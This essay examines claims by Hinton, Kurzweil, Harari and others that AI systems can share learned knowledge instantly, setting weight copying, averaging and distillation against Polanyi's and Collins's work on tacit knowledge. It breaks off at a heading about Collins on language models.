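# Could AI learn all human knowledge and share it instantly? The limits of knowledge transfer between machines

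## What the claim says and how machines hold knowledge

Knowledge transfer between machines means passing what one trained computer system has learned to another, so that the second does not have to learn it from scratch. Humans pass knowledge on slowly, by talking, writing and practising together. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, stores what it has learned in a file of numbers, which computers can copy quickly and accurately. Several well-known writers have concluded from this difference that machines will come to know everything humans know, and that whatever one machine learns, all of them will know instantly.

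The inventor Ray Kurzweil made nearly the full claim in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). If he learns French, he cannot easily download that knowledge to someone else, because it is stored in intricate patterns of connections and chemical concentrations in his brain. He predicted that machines will "share immediately what they learn with billions of other machines" and will eventually master all human knowledge as well as their own. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a more modest claim in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), where he imagined billions of AI doctors, each looking after one person. When a laboratory produces a new medicine, nobody can immediately update every human doctor in the world, but someone could update all the AI doctors "within a split second". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural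 networks, put the claim most briefly. MIT Sloan quoted him as saying that when one model learns anything, "all the others know it".

### Four statements in one

Taken at full strength, the claim contains four statements:

1. A machine could learn everything that humans know.
2. Its owner could send what it has learned to other machines.
3. The sending would be instant.
4. Every machine that received it could then do what the sender can do.

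Any of these can be true while another is false. Harari tells the story of AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess in four hours by playing against itself and then, in 100 games against the 2016 computer champion, won 28 and drew 72. If the trained program is copied to a million suitable computers, each will play at that strength, but the copies will contain only knowledge of chess. A file can also arrive complete and usable but a day late. Or it can reach a robot intact and instantly but be of little use because the robot's hands differ from those of the robot that did the learning.

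Kurzweil's argument depends on all four statements, although he says only that machines will share knowledge "immediately" and that they will "ultimately" master all human knowledge. Harari's argument doesn't require any machine to learn everything, because the doctors in his example need news of only one disease or one medicine at a time.

### How a neural network holds what it has learned

A neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and, usually after one more small calculation, passes on the result. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that hold what the network has learned, and a large language model has billions of them. The *architecture* specifies the kinds of layer, their sizes and how they connect. A computer cannot use a file of weights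 without the architecture.

Training sets the weights. Their starting values, usually random, are called the *initialization*. Hinton recalled in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most computer scientists once thought a network with random connection strengths could never learn anything complicated. He described the basic problem as how to decide whether to increase or decrease the strength of each connection.

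A very small network shows how this goes. It has one weight, and its job is to predict a taxi fare by multiplying the length of the ride by that weight. Say the weight starts at 2. For a ride of 3 kilometres the network predicts 6 dollars, but the passenger paid 12, so the prediction is 6 dollars too low. A common training rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

The learning rate is a small constant that keeps any one example from having too much effect. If it is 0.01, the change is 0.01 × 6 × 3 = 0.18. The weight rises to 2.18 and the prediction for the same ride to 6.54 dollars, which is still wrong, but closer. After twenty-five rounds on the same ride, the prediction is about 11.43 dollars. The weight is approaching 4, the price per kilometre, which nobody typed in.

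This kind of change in the weights is called an *update*, and a language model goes through an enormous number of them. In basic training, the model's task is to predict the next piece of a text. Its error is larger the less probability it gave to the piece that came next. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that error.

A network with a single weight ends up at the same value wherever it starts, but one with more weights may not. The taxi network might have two weights in a row, so that it multiplies the kilometres by the first and the result by the second. Weights of 1 and 4 give perfect fares, and so do weights of 8 and 0.5. Two networks with different initializations could end at these two settings. Averaging them weight by weight gives 4.5 and 2.25, which prices the 3-kilometre ride at just over 30 dollars instead of 12. Two networks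 can therefore learn the same thing but store it in weights that don't work when averaged.

A given fact also has no single location in the file. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), which proposes a method for moving knowledge between language models of different sizes, describes the link between knowledge and neurons as many-to-many, meaning that one item involves many neurons and one neuron takes part in many items. Overwriting some weights to add one piece of knowledge can therefore disturb unrelated calculations. Brains seem to be similar. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton recounts how the psychologist Karl Lashley removed bits of rats' brains and found that the rats still remembered things, because the memory for how to do something lies in many parts of the brain. If a network had learned Kurzweil's French, that knowledge would not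 be a separate section that someone could cut out and paste into another network.

A company can give a finished model new information in two main ways. It can *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which changes the weights. Or it can leave the weights unchanged and put the information in the model's *context*, the text the model reads while it answers. A chatbot that refers to a remark from ten minutes ago is using its context.

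A model that is given a stored conversation can look as if it has learned from it. In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean article whose title asks whether AI copies really learn and share instantly, a critic objects to Hinton's comparison of digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. The critic says the comparison makes the public imagine models learning from their users in real time, when today's large language models do nearly all their learning before release and only attach the stored conversation to each new request. Hinton's view of current models is not far from the critic's. The software company Workday reports that in a talk he named "fast weights", connections that adapt while a model is working, as something present systems lack.

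### Four routes from one machine to another

The simplest way to transfer what a network has learned is to copy all its weights. The receiver must have the same architecture, and the copy replaces its existing weights, so copying duplicates a model but adds nothing to one that has learned something else. The Korean critic notes that even identical copies can produce slightly different results, because chips and their software round numbers differently. He accepts that the copies are the same in function, which is enough for most purposes.

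Copies can also keep learning separately and send each other only their updates. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical agents that learn from thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned by averaging. In the taxi example, one copy of the one-weight network might compute a change of +0.18 from its 3-kilometre ride, while another computes +0.50 from a 5-kilometre ride that cost 20 dollars. Both then apply the average, +0.34, so each copy learns from a ride it never processed. The OhmyNews critic asks what should happen when one server's data would lower a weight and another's would raise it, as they would if the second taxi drove in a cheaper city.

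In a third method, *distillation*, one model (the student) trains to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The student needs only examples of those outputs, not the teacher's weights, so the two models can have different architectures. In his abstract, Hinton describes this kind of teaching as the way to get knowledge out of an analog computer, whose learning depends on the quirks of its particular hardware, and he calls the process "slow and painful".

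In the last route, one model passes information to another while the receiving model is working, without changing the weights in the receiving model's main network. The information may be ordinary text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) includes a comparison method in which a helper model is given a question and must state the most essential background knowledge in one clear sentence, without giving the answer. The helper may also pass on its internal states, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes the question. In one test, the helper had about 8 billion weights and the receiver about 4 billion, and both came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. On multiple-choice school science questions, the small model scored 87.8% alone and the large one 92.0%. The small model also reached 92.0% when the large model's states were blended into its own in the best proportion. When the large model's states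 replaced its own entirely, it scored 83.6%, lower than it did alone.

Those two models are closely related. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) has models exchange internal states through a common format that they learn. It tests this both with models that descend from one original and with models trained separately from the start, though all of them must divide text into the same vocabulary of pieces. *Latent Bridge* (2026) notes that a model drawing on another's internal states needs the other model at the moment of answering, whereas a distilled student works on its own once distillation is finished.

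How close any of these routes comes to "instant" depends partly on the connection's *bandwidth*, the number of bits it carries per second, and its *latency*, the delay before the first bit of a message arrives. Latency accounts for nearly all of the transfer time for a short message, such as a one-sentence hint of about a thousand bits. Light in a glass fibre needs roughly a tenth of a second to get halfway round the Earth. Bandwidth matters more for a large message. Hinton has said, in a podcast passage reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies of a model with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they pool their updates. Sending a trillion bits takes about 17 minutes at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection. Sending less data reduces that time, and *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* gives the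 small size of a layer's outputs, compared with the layer's weights, as one reason for sending the outputs. A student model must still train after the data arrive, and a faster connection does not shorten that training.

### Having a file, answering from it, performing the skill

People may mean different things when they call a machine knowledgeable. It may store information, as a phone does with a French dictionary and grammar in its memory. It may answer questions from that information, as a program does when it gives *pris* as the past participle of *prendre*. Or it may perform a skill, such as holding up one side of an argument in French. Today's language models can do all of this in writing, which makes Kurzweil's example a favourable one for his claim.

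Copying a surgery textbook, or a language model that can pass a surgery exam, does not by itself copy a surgeon's skill. The model can answer a question about which knot to tie on a blood vessel, but tying it takes hands, and a robot's skill depends on its *embodiment*, the particular body, sensors and motors through which it acts.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down for others to use, such as a table of doses or the steps of a proof. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how hard a surgeon can pull a suture before the tissue tears.

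Three positions on the claim differ on where the difficulty lies. Hinton holds that identical digital copies can share whatever any one of them learns, so together they can learn far more than any person. The philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins are the main sources for the view that much human skill is tacit and that nobody can pass it on in words. The third position is that gathering knowledge is the slow step, because experiments, observation and practice take time no matter how quickly the results can be shared.

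## The case that machines can share everything they learn

Geoffrey Hinton once predicted a move to computers that work more like brains, with messy, partly analog hardware, according to an article quoted in New Savanna (2022). He had always believed that making AI more brain-like would make it smarter. Then, as he recalls in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he "suddenly realized" that digital systems have something much better than our brains, because their copies can pool what they learn. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* lists this advantage, along with the rapid progress of large language models, among his reasons for warning about AI.

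### Copies that study different data

Hinton's argument starts from the fact that the same program with the same numbers behaves the same way on different digital computers. Their circuits treat every voltage as a 0 or a 1, so small differences between chips don't affect the result. A trained network's weights therefore work as well on a computer in Toronto as on the one in California where the network was trained.

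The owner can therefore have many copies study different data and pool their changes by one rule:

new weights = old weights + average of the changes that all the copies computed

Every copy began with the same weights and adds the same average, so afterwards they are identical again and can repeat the procedure.

The taxi network shows why this works. Its two copies averaged their changes, and each changed its weight by 0.34. A single network that averaged the changes from both rides before updating its weight would have made the same change. For that one step, two copies learn exactly what one copy would have learned from both rides, in about half the time. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarizes a lecture in Hobart in which Hinton imagined 10,000 copies that each look at a different part of the internet and all benefit from what the others saw. In the abstract of another talk,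 Hinton gives this sharing as the reason chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

The copies match a single network exactly only if they average after every step. When they train separately for longer, they drift apart, and only experiments can show whether averaging still works.

Hinton says this kind of sharing requires copies of "exactly the same neural network", a phrase from University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave in June 2025. An attendee's notes on another of his 2025 talks, justunsix's *Frontiers of AI*, also limit easy sharing to agents with the same model. Averaging weights does not work between GPT-4 and Gemini, or between a large and a small model from the same company. Hinton's other condition is that the hardware must be digital, so that a given weight has the same effect everywhere.

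The critic in OhmyNews thinks the word "exactly" misleads people, because engineers mentally add "almost" while the public takes it literally. He also says that a server handling many conversations at once already uses a great deal of computing time and electricity. Turning those conversations into useful changes in the weights would take more work, and someone would have to store the new weights and send them to the other servers. These objections count against the idea that chatbots could learn together from their conversations, but much less against Hinton's account of training, where the copies have no users to serve and the engineers have prepared the data beforehand.

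### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Hinton contrasts this with what he calls *mortal computation*, in which a system's knowledge depends on one physical device and is lost when that device stops working. His main example is the brain, where the strengths of the connections suit one person's particular neurons and would be useless in another person's head.

A machine could work this way too. To multiply an input by a weight, a digital chip performs many small switching operations on 0s and 1s. In an analog chip, the input can be a voltage and the weight can be a component's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The resulting current is the product of the two, and currents that meet in one wire add up. This takes very little power, but no two manufactured components are exactly alike.

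Imagine two analog taxi meters, each with a dial that sets the weight. On the first meter, position 8 gives a weight of 4. The second meter's component conducts 10% less, so position 8 gives 3.6. Training sets the first meter to position 8, where it correctly charges 12 dollars for a 3-kilometre ride. If the owner copies that setting to the second meter, it charges 10.80 dollars. The second meter needs a position of about 8.9, which has to be found by training it separately.

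Someone with two dials could measure the difference between them and correct for it. A network with billions of such components is much harder to correct, because training fits each one to the quirks of the others. Better measurement might still make copying possible, so the barrier for machines may be an engineering problem. Nobody has a way to read the connection strengths in one person's brain or set them in another's.

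That leaves only distillation, or teaching by imitation, which Hinton calls slow and painful. A digital model's knowledge, by contrast, survives as long as someone keeps the weights. "We have actually solved the problem of resurrection," Hinton told his audience in Hobart. An owner could save the weights on tape, destroy every computer that ran the model, build new hardware and start it again.

The drawback of sharing knowledge this way is that digital chips use far more power than a brain and have to be manufactured very precisely, whereas brains grow. According to the attendee's notes, Hinton thinks digital computation is preferable if the energy is available.

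In his abstract, Hinton says another advantage of digital machines is that they can use backpropagation. This method works out how much each weight contributed to an error, which requires an accurate description of the calculation that produced the error. A digital computer has that description, but an analog device with unknown quirks needs a learning method that can exploit its properties without a good model of them. Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

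### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton says a sentence carries about 100 bits from one person to another. (Stored as text, it takes up more like a thousand, but letters are so predictable that each one carries only about a bit of new information.) In the Hobart lecture he compared this with a billion bits for two digital agents that average their weights, a ratio of ten million to one. The figure in the podcast passage that CEOInterviews reproduces is a trillion bits, which would make the ratio ten billion to one.

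The trillion-bit figure comes from the size of the models. In *AI may soon outsmart humans*, an article for PoliticsHome, Hinton writes that a language model uses about a trillion learnt weights to interpret text. If each copy sends even one bit per weight, its message is about a trillion bits long. The lower figure would fit a model with about a billion weights.

Either way, the gap is very large. Someone speaking one 100-bit sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 19 months to convey a billion bits and nearly 1,600 years to convey a trillion. This comparison assumes that a bit in a weight change is worth as much as a bit in a sentence, which is open to doubt.

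Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reports that the same podcast interview drew attention mainly because Hinton said in it that AI models are already conscious. Everything he says about copying and averaging could be true even if they are not.

### Does sharing make digital learning better?

Hinton also thinks large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation. In a CBS interview, part of which Digital Scholarship reproduces, he pointed out that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Yet the chatbot knows far more, he said, which "suggests it's got a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

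Parallel copies alone don't show that machines learn better than people. A chatbot may know thousands of times more than a person because it has processed thousands of times more text. If 10,000 people could each read for a year and then combine their memories, the group would be very well-read, but that wouldn't show that any of them had become a better learner. Similarly, when 10,000 copies each process one page and average their changes, they end up where a single copy would be if it had processed all 10,000 pages and taken one step. The copies save time, but they don't learn more from each page. A fair test of the learning method would give a person and a machine the same amount of experience and compare what each had learned.

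The best reply for Hinton is that his conclusion is about the whole system. People cannot combine their memories, so each of 10,000 human readers knows only a small part of what the group has read. A company with 10,000 copies of a model ends up with a single model that has learned from everything the copies read. If the company wants a system that knows a great deal, it may not matter much that each copy learns inefficiently.

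More reading explains where a model's knowledge came from, but not how it all fits into a hundredth as many connections as a brain has. This size comparison is weaker than it looks, because a brain also has to see, hear and run a body, and a biological connection may not be comparable with a single weight.

The reply is strongest where there is plenty of data to divide among the copies, as there has been with text. If there is only one experiment to learn from, 10,000 copies have little advantage over a single copy.

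### From shared files to shared minds

Other writers reached similar conclusions by different reasoning, some of them well before Hinton. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil writes that machines can pool their computing power and memories as well as send files, and that a million of them can join to become one and then separate again. He has often used speech recognition to show how easily a trained skill can spread. Researchers spend years training one computer to recognize continuous speech, and a customer can then load the result.

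The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), lists duplicability and memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds. A copy of a program starts with everything the original had, unlike a human child, who is born knowing nothing of what its parents learned. He imagines a billion copies of one AI that synchronize their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Bostrom's condition, like Hinton's, means that sharing would not work between just any two machines, because direct transfer of memories needs a standard format.

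Harari's version requires the least of the technology. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he gives AI two advantages over human workers, which Perpetual Canon's *Lessons for 2019, Or, How to Write a Global Story* (2018) summarizes as the ability to connect to an integrated network and to update quickly. A review on PaperbackSwap quotes him as saying that individual humans are likely to be replaced by such a network rather than by millions of separate robots and computers. If so, comparing one AI doctor with one human doctor would be a mistake, because the AI doctor would be connected to the rest of the network.

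In Harari's example, a laboratory announces a new medicine, so people have already done the learning and written down the result. The network only has to distribute it, which a shared database that every AI doctor consults could do without any averaging of weights. The example makes Harari's claim easy to believe, but it is little evidence that machines can share skills that nobody has written down. Fast updating also spreads mistakes. If the announcement gives the wrong dose, every AI doctor receives it at once.

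### A company staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel directly addresses unwritten skill. He imagines companies in which AIs do all the work and management. He assumes these AIs can already do basically anything a human can, and asks what a company could do with workers it can copy.

A company staffed by AIs could copy its best workers. Google might have a million AI software engineers equivalent to its most famous human ones, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". A company has to train such a worker only once, so it could justify deeper training than would make sense for one human, such as a doctorate in every relevant field. It could also copy an entire team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

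The copies would then report back. Patel's example is a central AI modelled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which he calls "mega-Sundar". A human chief executive sees filtered reports and attends a few meetings. Mega-Sundar would send out specialized copies of itself and reabsorb what they learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel expects it to do more than average the copies' changes. It could read their written summaries, take in their internal states directly, or alter specific weights to add an insight.

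He connects this with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea that societies act as "collective brains", whose inventiveness depends on how many minds they contain and how freely knowledge moves between them. Humans spend years, often decades, teaching one another what they need to know for their jobs. Patel suggests this may be why top achievers in many fields are getting older, since it takes longer to reach the frontier of knowledge. He thinks an AI company would have far more minds and perfect transfer between them, so ideas would spread instantly and the company would preserve all the tacit knowledge of millions of copies.

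This is the most ambitious version of the case, and part of it is strong. If a machine has a skill that nobody can describe, its owner can still share it by copying the weights. But the machine must first have the skill, and Patel assumes that it does. The merging is also much more speculative than the copying, which is routine. Reabsorbing millions of separate experiences with nothing lost would need methods that he names but doesn't work out. He is 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

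Patel also sees limits to sharing. In a footnote he considers whether AIs should keep communicating in something like words even if they could exchange their full internal states, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters in it. The copies in a company could also all agree and be wrong. He thinks the company would still need profits and losses in the market to show whether its plans work.

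Sharing would also be limited between companies. When labour is cheap to copy, he argues, the knowledge and data a firm owns are what set it apart. General Motors might hire away Tesla's engineers, but it couldn't get Tesla's driving model or the hours of driving behind it without stealing them. On this account, knowledge would move freely within each firm, but firms would have more reason than ever to keep it from one another.

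### Robots that learn as a fleet

Hinton told his Toronto audience that neural networks could learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world. Humanoid robot companies have built their plans on a similar hope, and they also hope to share skills across a whole fleet.

The idea is older than the current robots. *One Brain to Teach Them All*, in Communications of the ACM, described Google's self-driving cars in much the same terms, reporting that when one car learned to get through an intersection, all the others did too. The article also described a more limited kind of sharing through RoboBrain, a database for robots of different makes. One robot could pass on where to grip a cup, but not how to move an arm, because the database had no information about the receiving robot's body.

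Brett Adcock, the head of the robot maker Figure AI, made a strong form of the claim in June 2025. *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids* (Shimabukuro, 2026), an article written with the help of an AI, quotes him from press reports. Adcock said that his children have to learn to walk, but his robots can share a neural network, so a newly built robot can do what the others already do. He concluded that the industry might end up with a single winner, because a larger fleet gathers more experience, which makes the robots better and sells more of them.

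Elon Musk's plan for Tesla's Optimus robots, which Shimabukuro reports from a February 2026 podcast, focuses more on gathering experience than on sharing it. Tesla's cars could collect data while their owners drove them. A robot that doesn't work yet has no owner to take it anywhere, and Musk said that Tesla cannot simply send such robots out to collect data. He wants an "Optimus Academy" instead, where at least 10,000 robots, and perhaps 20,000 or 30,000, would practise different tasks. If sharing were the hard part, one robot could practise for all of them, and he would have little reason to build so many.

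Shimabukuro distinguishes what Adcock describes from live sharing. Robots of one model run the same weights, which the manufacturer replaces from time to time. To replace them, it has to collect data, retrain the network, check that the new version is safe around people and send it out, which takes hours or days. He found no published evidence of a fleet whose robots update one another in real time. There is also currently no way for a Tesla robot to pass what it has learned to a Figure robot.

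## The case that much human skill cannot be handed over

Harari's AI doctors can all learn of a new medicine at once because a laboratory has already written down what they need to know. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born physical chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that people can't write down most of their skills. He made the argument in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell."

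### Why rules don't make a cyclist

One of Polanyi's examples is recognizing a familiar face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, but they can't say how they do it. Police can help a witness put together a good likeness by offering pictures of noses, eyes and mouths to choose from, but Polanyi argued that the witness still can't say how they match each picture to their memory.

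He explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. Someone hammering a nail feels the handle press against the palm but concentrates on the nail. In Polanyi's terms, the person attends *from* the feelings in the hand *to* the nail, using those feelings without examining them. People attend from the features of a face to the whole face in the same way. A pianist who starts watching her fingers instead of following the music is likely to stumble. An expert who tries to list the details of a skill therefore has to stop using them in the usual way, and the list leaves out how they worked together.

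In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi gives a rule for keeping a bicycle upright. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle back up. The curve has to be tighter when the bicycle leans more or moves more slowly. For small angles, with gravity included, the rule is:

radius of the curve = speed² ÷ (9.8 × angle of lean)

The speed is in metres per second and the angle in radians. A cyclist doing 18 kilometres an hour (5 metres per second) who leans by 5 degrees must steer along a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres.

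Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who learned it couldn't do the calculation fast enough to stay upright. Polanyi added that the rule omits other factors that matter in practice. More rules wouldn't be enough, because the rider would have to judge when and how to apply each one, and any rule for making that judgement would itself take judgement to apply. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

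This is a good argument against expecting anyone to learn a skill from a description alone, but it doesn't rule out other ways of passing a skill on. Polanyi himself recognized that apprentices learn by watching a master and copying what he does.

Buying the right equipment may not be enough either. Polanyi saw a factory in Hungary import a machine for blowing light bulbs, identical to one that worked well in Germany. The Hungarian machine failed to produce a single flawless bulb for a whole year.

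### Seven laboratories and a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar problem among physicists. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the electric current then tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians sent the current across the laser rather than along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form.

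The device was neither large nor expensive. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) estimated that the equipment cost £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government. He interviewed their scientists and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The case suited his purpose because he could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

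Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using unpublished reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. In four of the twelve transfers of knowledge Collins mapped, someone moved to another laboratory for a longer period. A single visit was often not enough. Scientists would come home, build a laser that didn't work and go back with more questions.

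Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn second-hand, from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to run and gave up.

The people with working lasers often didn't know why the lasers worked. One scientist told Collins he had four theories that contradicted each other. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British laboratory found them impossible to make. But another British laboratory succeeded with electrodes it had filed roughly to shape, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

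The length of one wire caused trouble too. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the electric charge, on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long and had too much inductance, meaning it resisted the sudden rise in current that the laser needed. Scientists who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the scientists could copy the frame without anyone understanding inductance.

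Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Better instructions might therefore have been enough. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and scientists at an American university began building a laser from it, but they first phoned the authors to check the measurements.

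Collins did not claim that it was impossible to build the laser from print. He also said his case was unusually suitable, because people in a new experimental field have had little time to absorb the unspoken knowledge during their training. But similar problems have lasted much longer elsewhere. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins blames at least some of that delay on a failure to transfer tacit knowledge.

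### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins later decided that he had been using the term "tacit knowledge" for different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided it into three kinds according to what keeps people from writing it down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge consists of things that people could describe if they made the effort, according to the book's description at Chicago Reference. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realize that a newcomer needs to be told. The length of the laser's wire is an example, because anyone could explain it in a sentence once physicists understood why it mattered. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers, says that a lot of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. The 1974 study is therefore good evidence that documents leave out important things, but weaker evidence that those things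 could never be written down.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from the human body and brain, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. Collins (2007) uses a thought experiment in *Bicycling on the Moon* to show how much depends on human limits. A bicycle topples slowly where gravity is weak, so a rider might have time to apply Polanyi's rule for balancing. A fast enough computer could apply it on Earth.

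*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. To ride a bicycle in traffic, a cyclist has to balance and also know what drivers expect and when people ignore the official rules. These conventions vary from place to place and change over time. A passage on Collins's book in Knowledge Problem (2010), an economics blog, calls them "unknowable to any entity but humans".

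Collins and Thorne explain the difference by comparing a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute by making the same movement every time, so a machine can copy the salute without understanding the army. The right way to greet someone depends on who the person is and what has just happened, and the same words in the wrong setting could seem like a joke or an insult. A machine therefore can't learn to greet people by repeating one recorded greeting.

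Most real skills mix all three kinds, as in Collins's example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks they can't judge how imperfect a loaf may be before it is unacceptable, because that depends on what people in a particular society expect of bread.

In his reply to reviewers, Collins says that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, so he sees no permanent barrier to machines there. He says people can't make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he doesn't rule out that a good enough explanation of how societies work might one day change this.

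Pinch (2013), another sociologist of science, questioned some of the examples Collins used and the conclusions he drew from them. The traffic example has become harder to defend, since driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several cities. They may follow traffic conventions in a different way from human drivers, but machines can evidently follow them at least in part.

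### Dreyfus on the body and the situation

When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), most AI programs worked by applying rules to lists of facts. Dreyfus argued that these programs could not determine which facts mattered.

Suppose a household robot detects smoke in a kitchen. Somebody might be making toast, or the house might be on fire. The robot could have a rule for telling these apart, but it would also need to know what to do if the smoke came from a birthday cake, and each new rule would need another for when to use it. Polanyi made a similar point about rules, but Dreyfus put more weight on how people avoid the problem. People are already in a situation, with needs and purposes, so the important things stand out without a search through everything they know.

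Human skill depends in large part on the body. When someone reaches for a cup, they notice it as something to pick up, and their hand adjusts as it moves. They don't first describe the cup's shape and position and then calculate a grip. Dreyfus took this view of skill from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Collins considers it a good account of somatic knowledge, but not of other kinds.

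Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Dreyfus became notorious for wrongly predicting that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Dreyfus argued that a grandmaster grasps the whole board at once, while a program has to search a tree of moves and replies that soon grows too large. Computers then became fast enough to search a little further down the tree, and to almost everyone's surprise that was enough to win.

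Collins thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he appears, because the computers didn't play the way people do. That supports Dreyfus's account of human skill but not his prediction, since a machine can do a job without doing it as a person would.

Neural networks avoid part of Dreyfus's original criticism, because nobody has to give them the rules. He took them more seriously than rule-based programs, but in the 1992 edition of his book he raised a different problem. A network has to generalize from its examples to new cases, and it could do so in many ways. Dreyfus argued that it would generalize as people do only if it shared something like their bodies, needs and experience.

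### Skills that disappear when people stop using them

A skill that exists only in the people who practise it can disappear even if every document about it survives. Polanyi gave the example of Antonio Stradivari, who routinely made violins that scientists with microscopes and chemical tests were still struggling to reproduce more than 200 years later.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that design work depends on judgement as well as written knowledge, and that designers gain this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs perform. If everyone stopped doing this work for a generation, their successors would have the documents but would have to reinvent part of the skill. This might still be possible, but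 it would be more like inventing the technology again than looking up a recipe. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore questioned the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the knowledge is on record.

A trained network doesn't seem to be at risk in this way. Design documents need a skilled reader, but if a network's weights are saved on tape, as in Hinton's example, a computer can run them even if nobody understands them or remembers how the model did its work.

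### Copying a skill that nobody can describe

The main reply to Polanyi is that a machine can learn a skill from examples, even though people may be unable to put it into words. Face recognition, Polanyi's own example of something people know but cannot tell, is now a standard feature of phones. To make a program that recognizes faces, engineers collect many labelled photographs and adjust a neural network's weights until it tells the people apart. They don't write rules for doing so, and they couldn't read such rules in the finished weights. If they copy the weights to another computer, it can recognize faces just as well.

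The reply doesn't refute Polanyi, because the engineers who copy the file still can't say how the program recognizes a face. But it shows that knowledge can be both tacit and easy to copy, which is never true of a human expert's skill. The copying works only between machines, so a trainee surgeon can't load the file. One machine must also already have the skill, as with Patel's AI engineers.

The reply works better for somatic knowledge than for Collins's other two kinds. A machine could learn to balance a bicycle by trial and error, and its owner could copy what it learned to other machines with similar bodies. Researchers need trials with real robots to find out how well this works for surgery or kitchen work.

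Training on examples works for relational knowledge only when the examples include the missing detail. A network trained on circuit diagrams would learn nothing about the length of the laser's wire, since the diagrams don't show it. If it had measurements from many working and failed lasers, it might find that those with short wires tended to work before any physicist had explained why. The visitors who copied the metal frame did much the same. But training on published articles won't reveal a detail that the scientists all kept out of them.

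Collective knowledge is the hard case, and here language models have made the argument more complicated.

### What Collins says about language models

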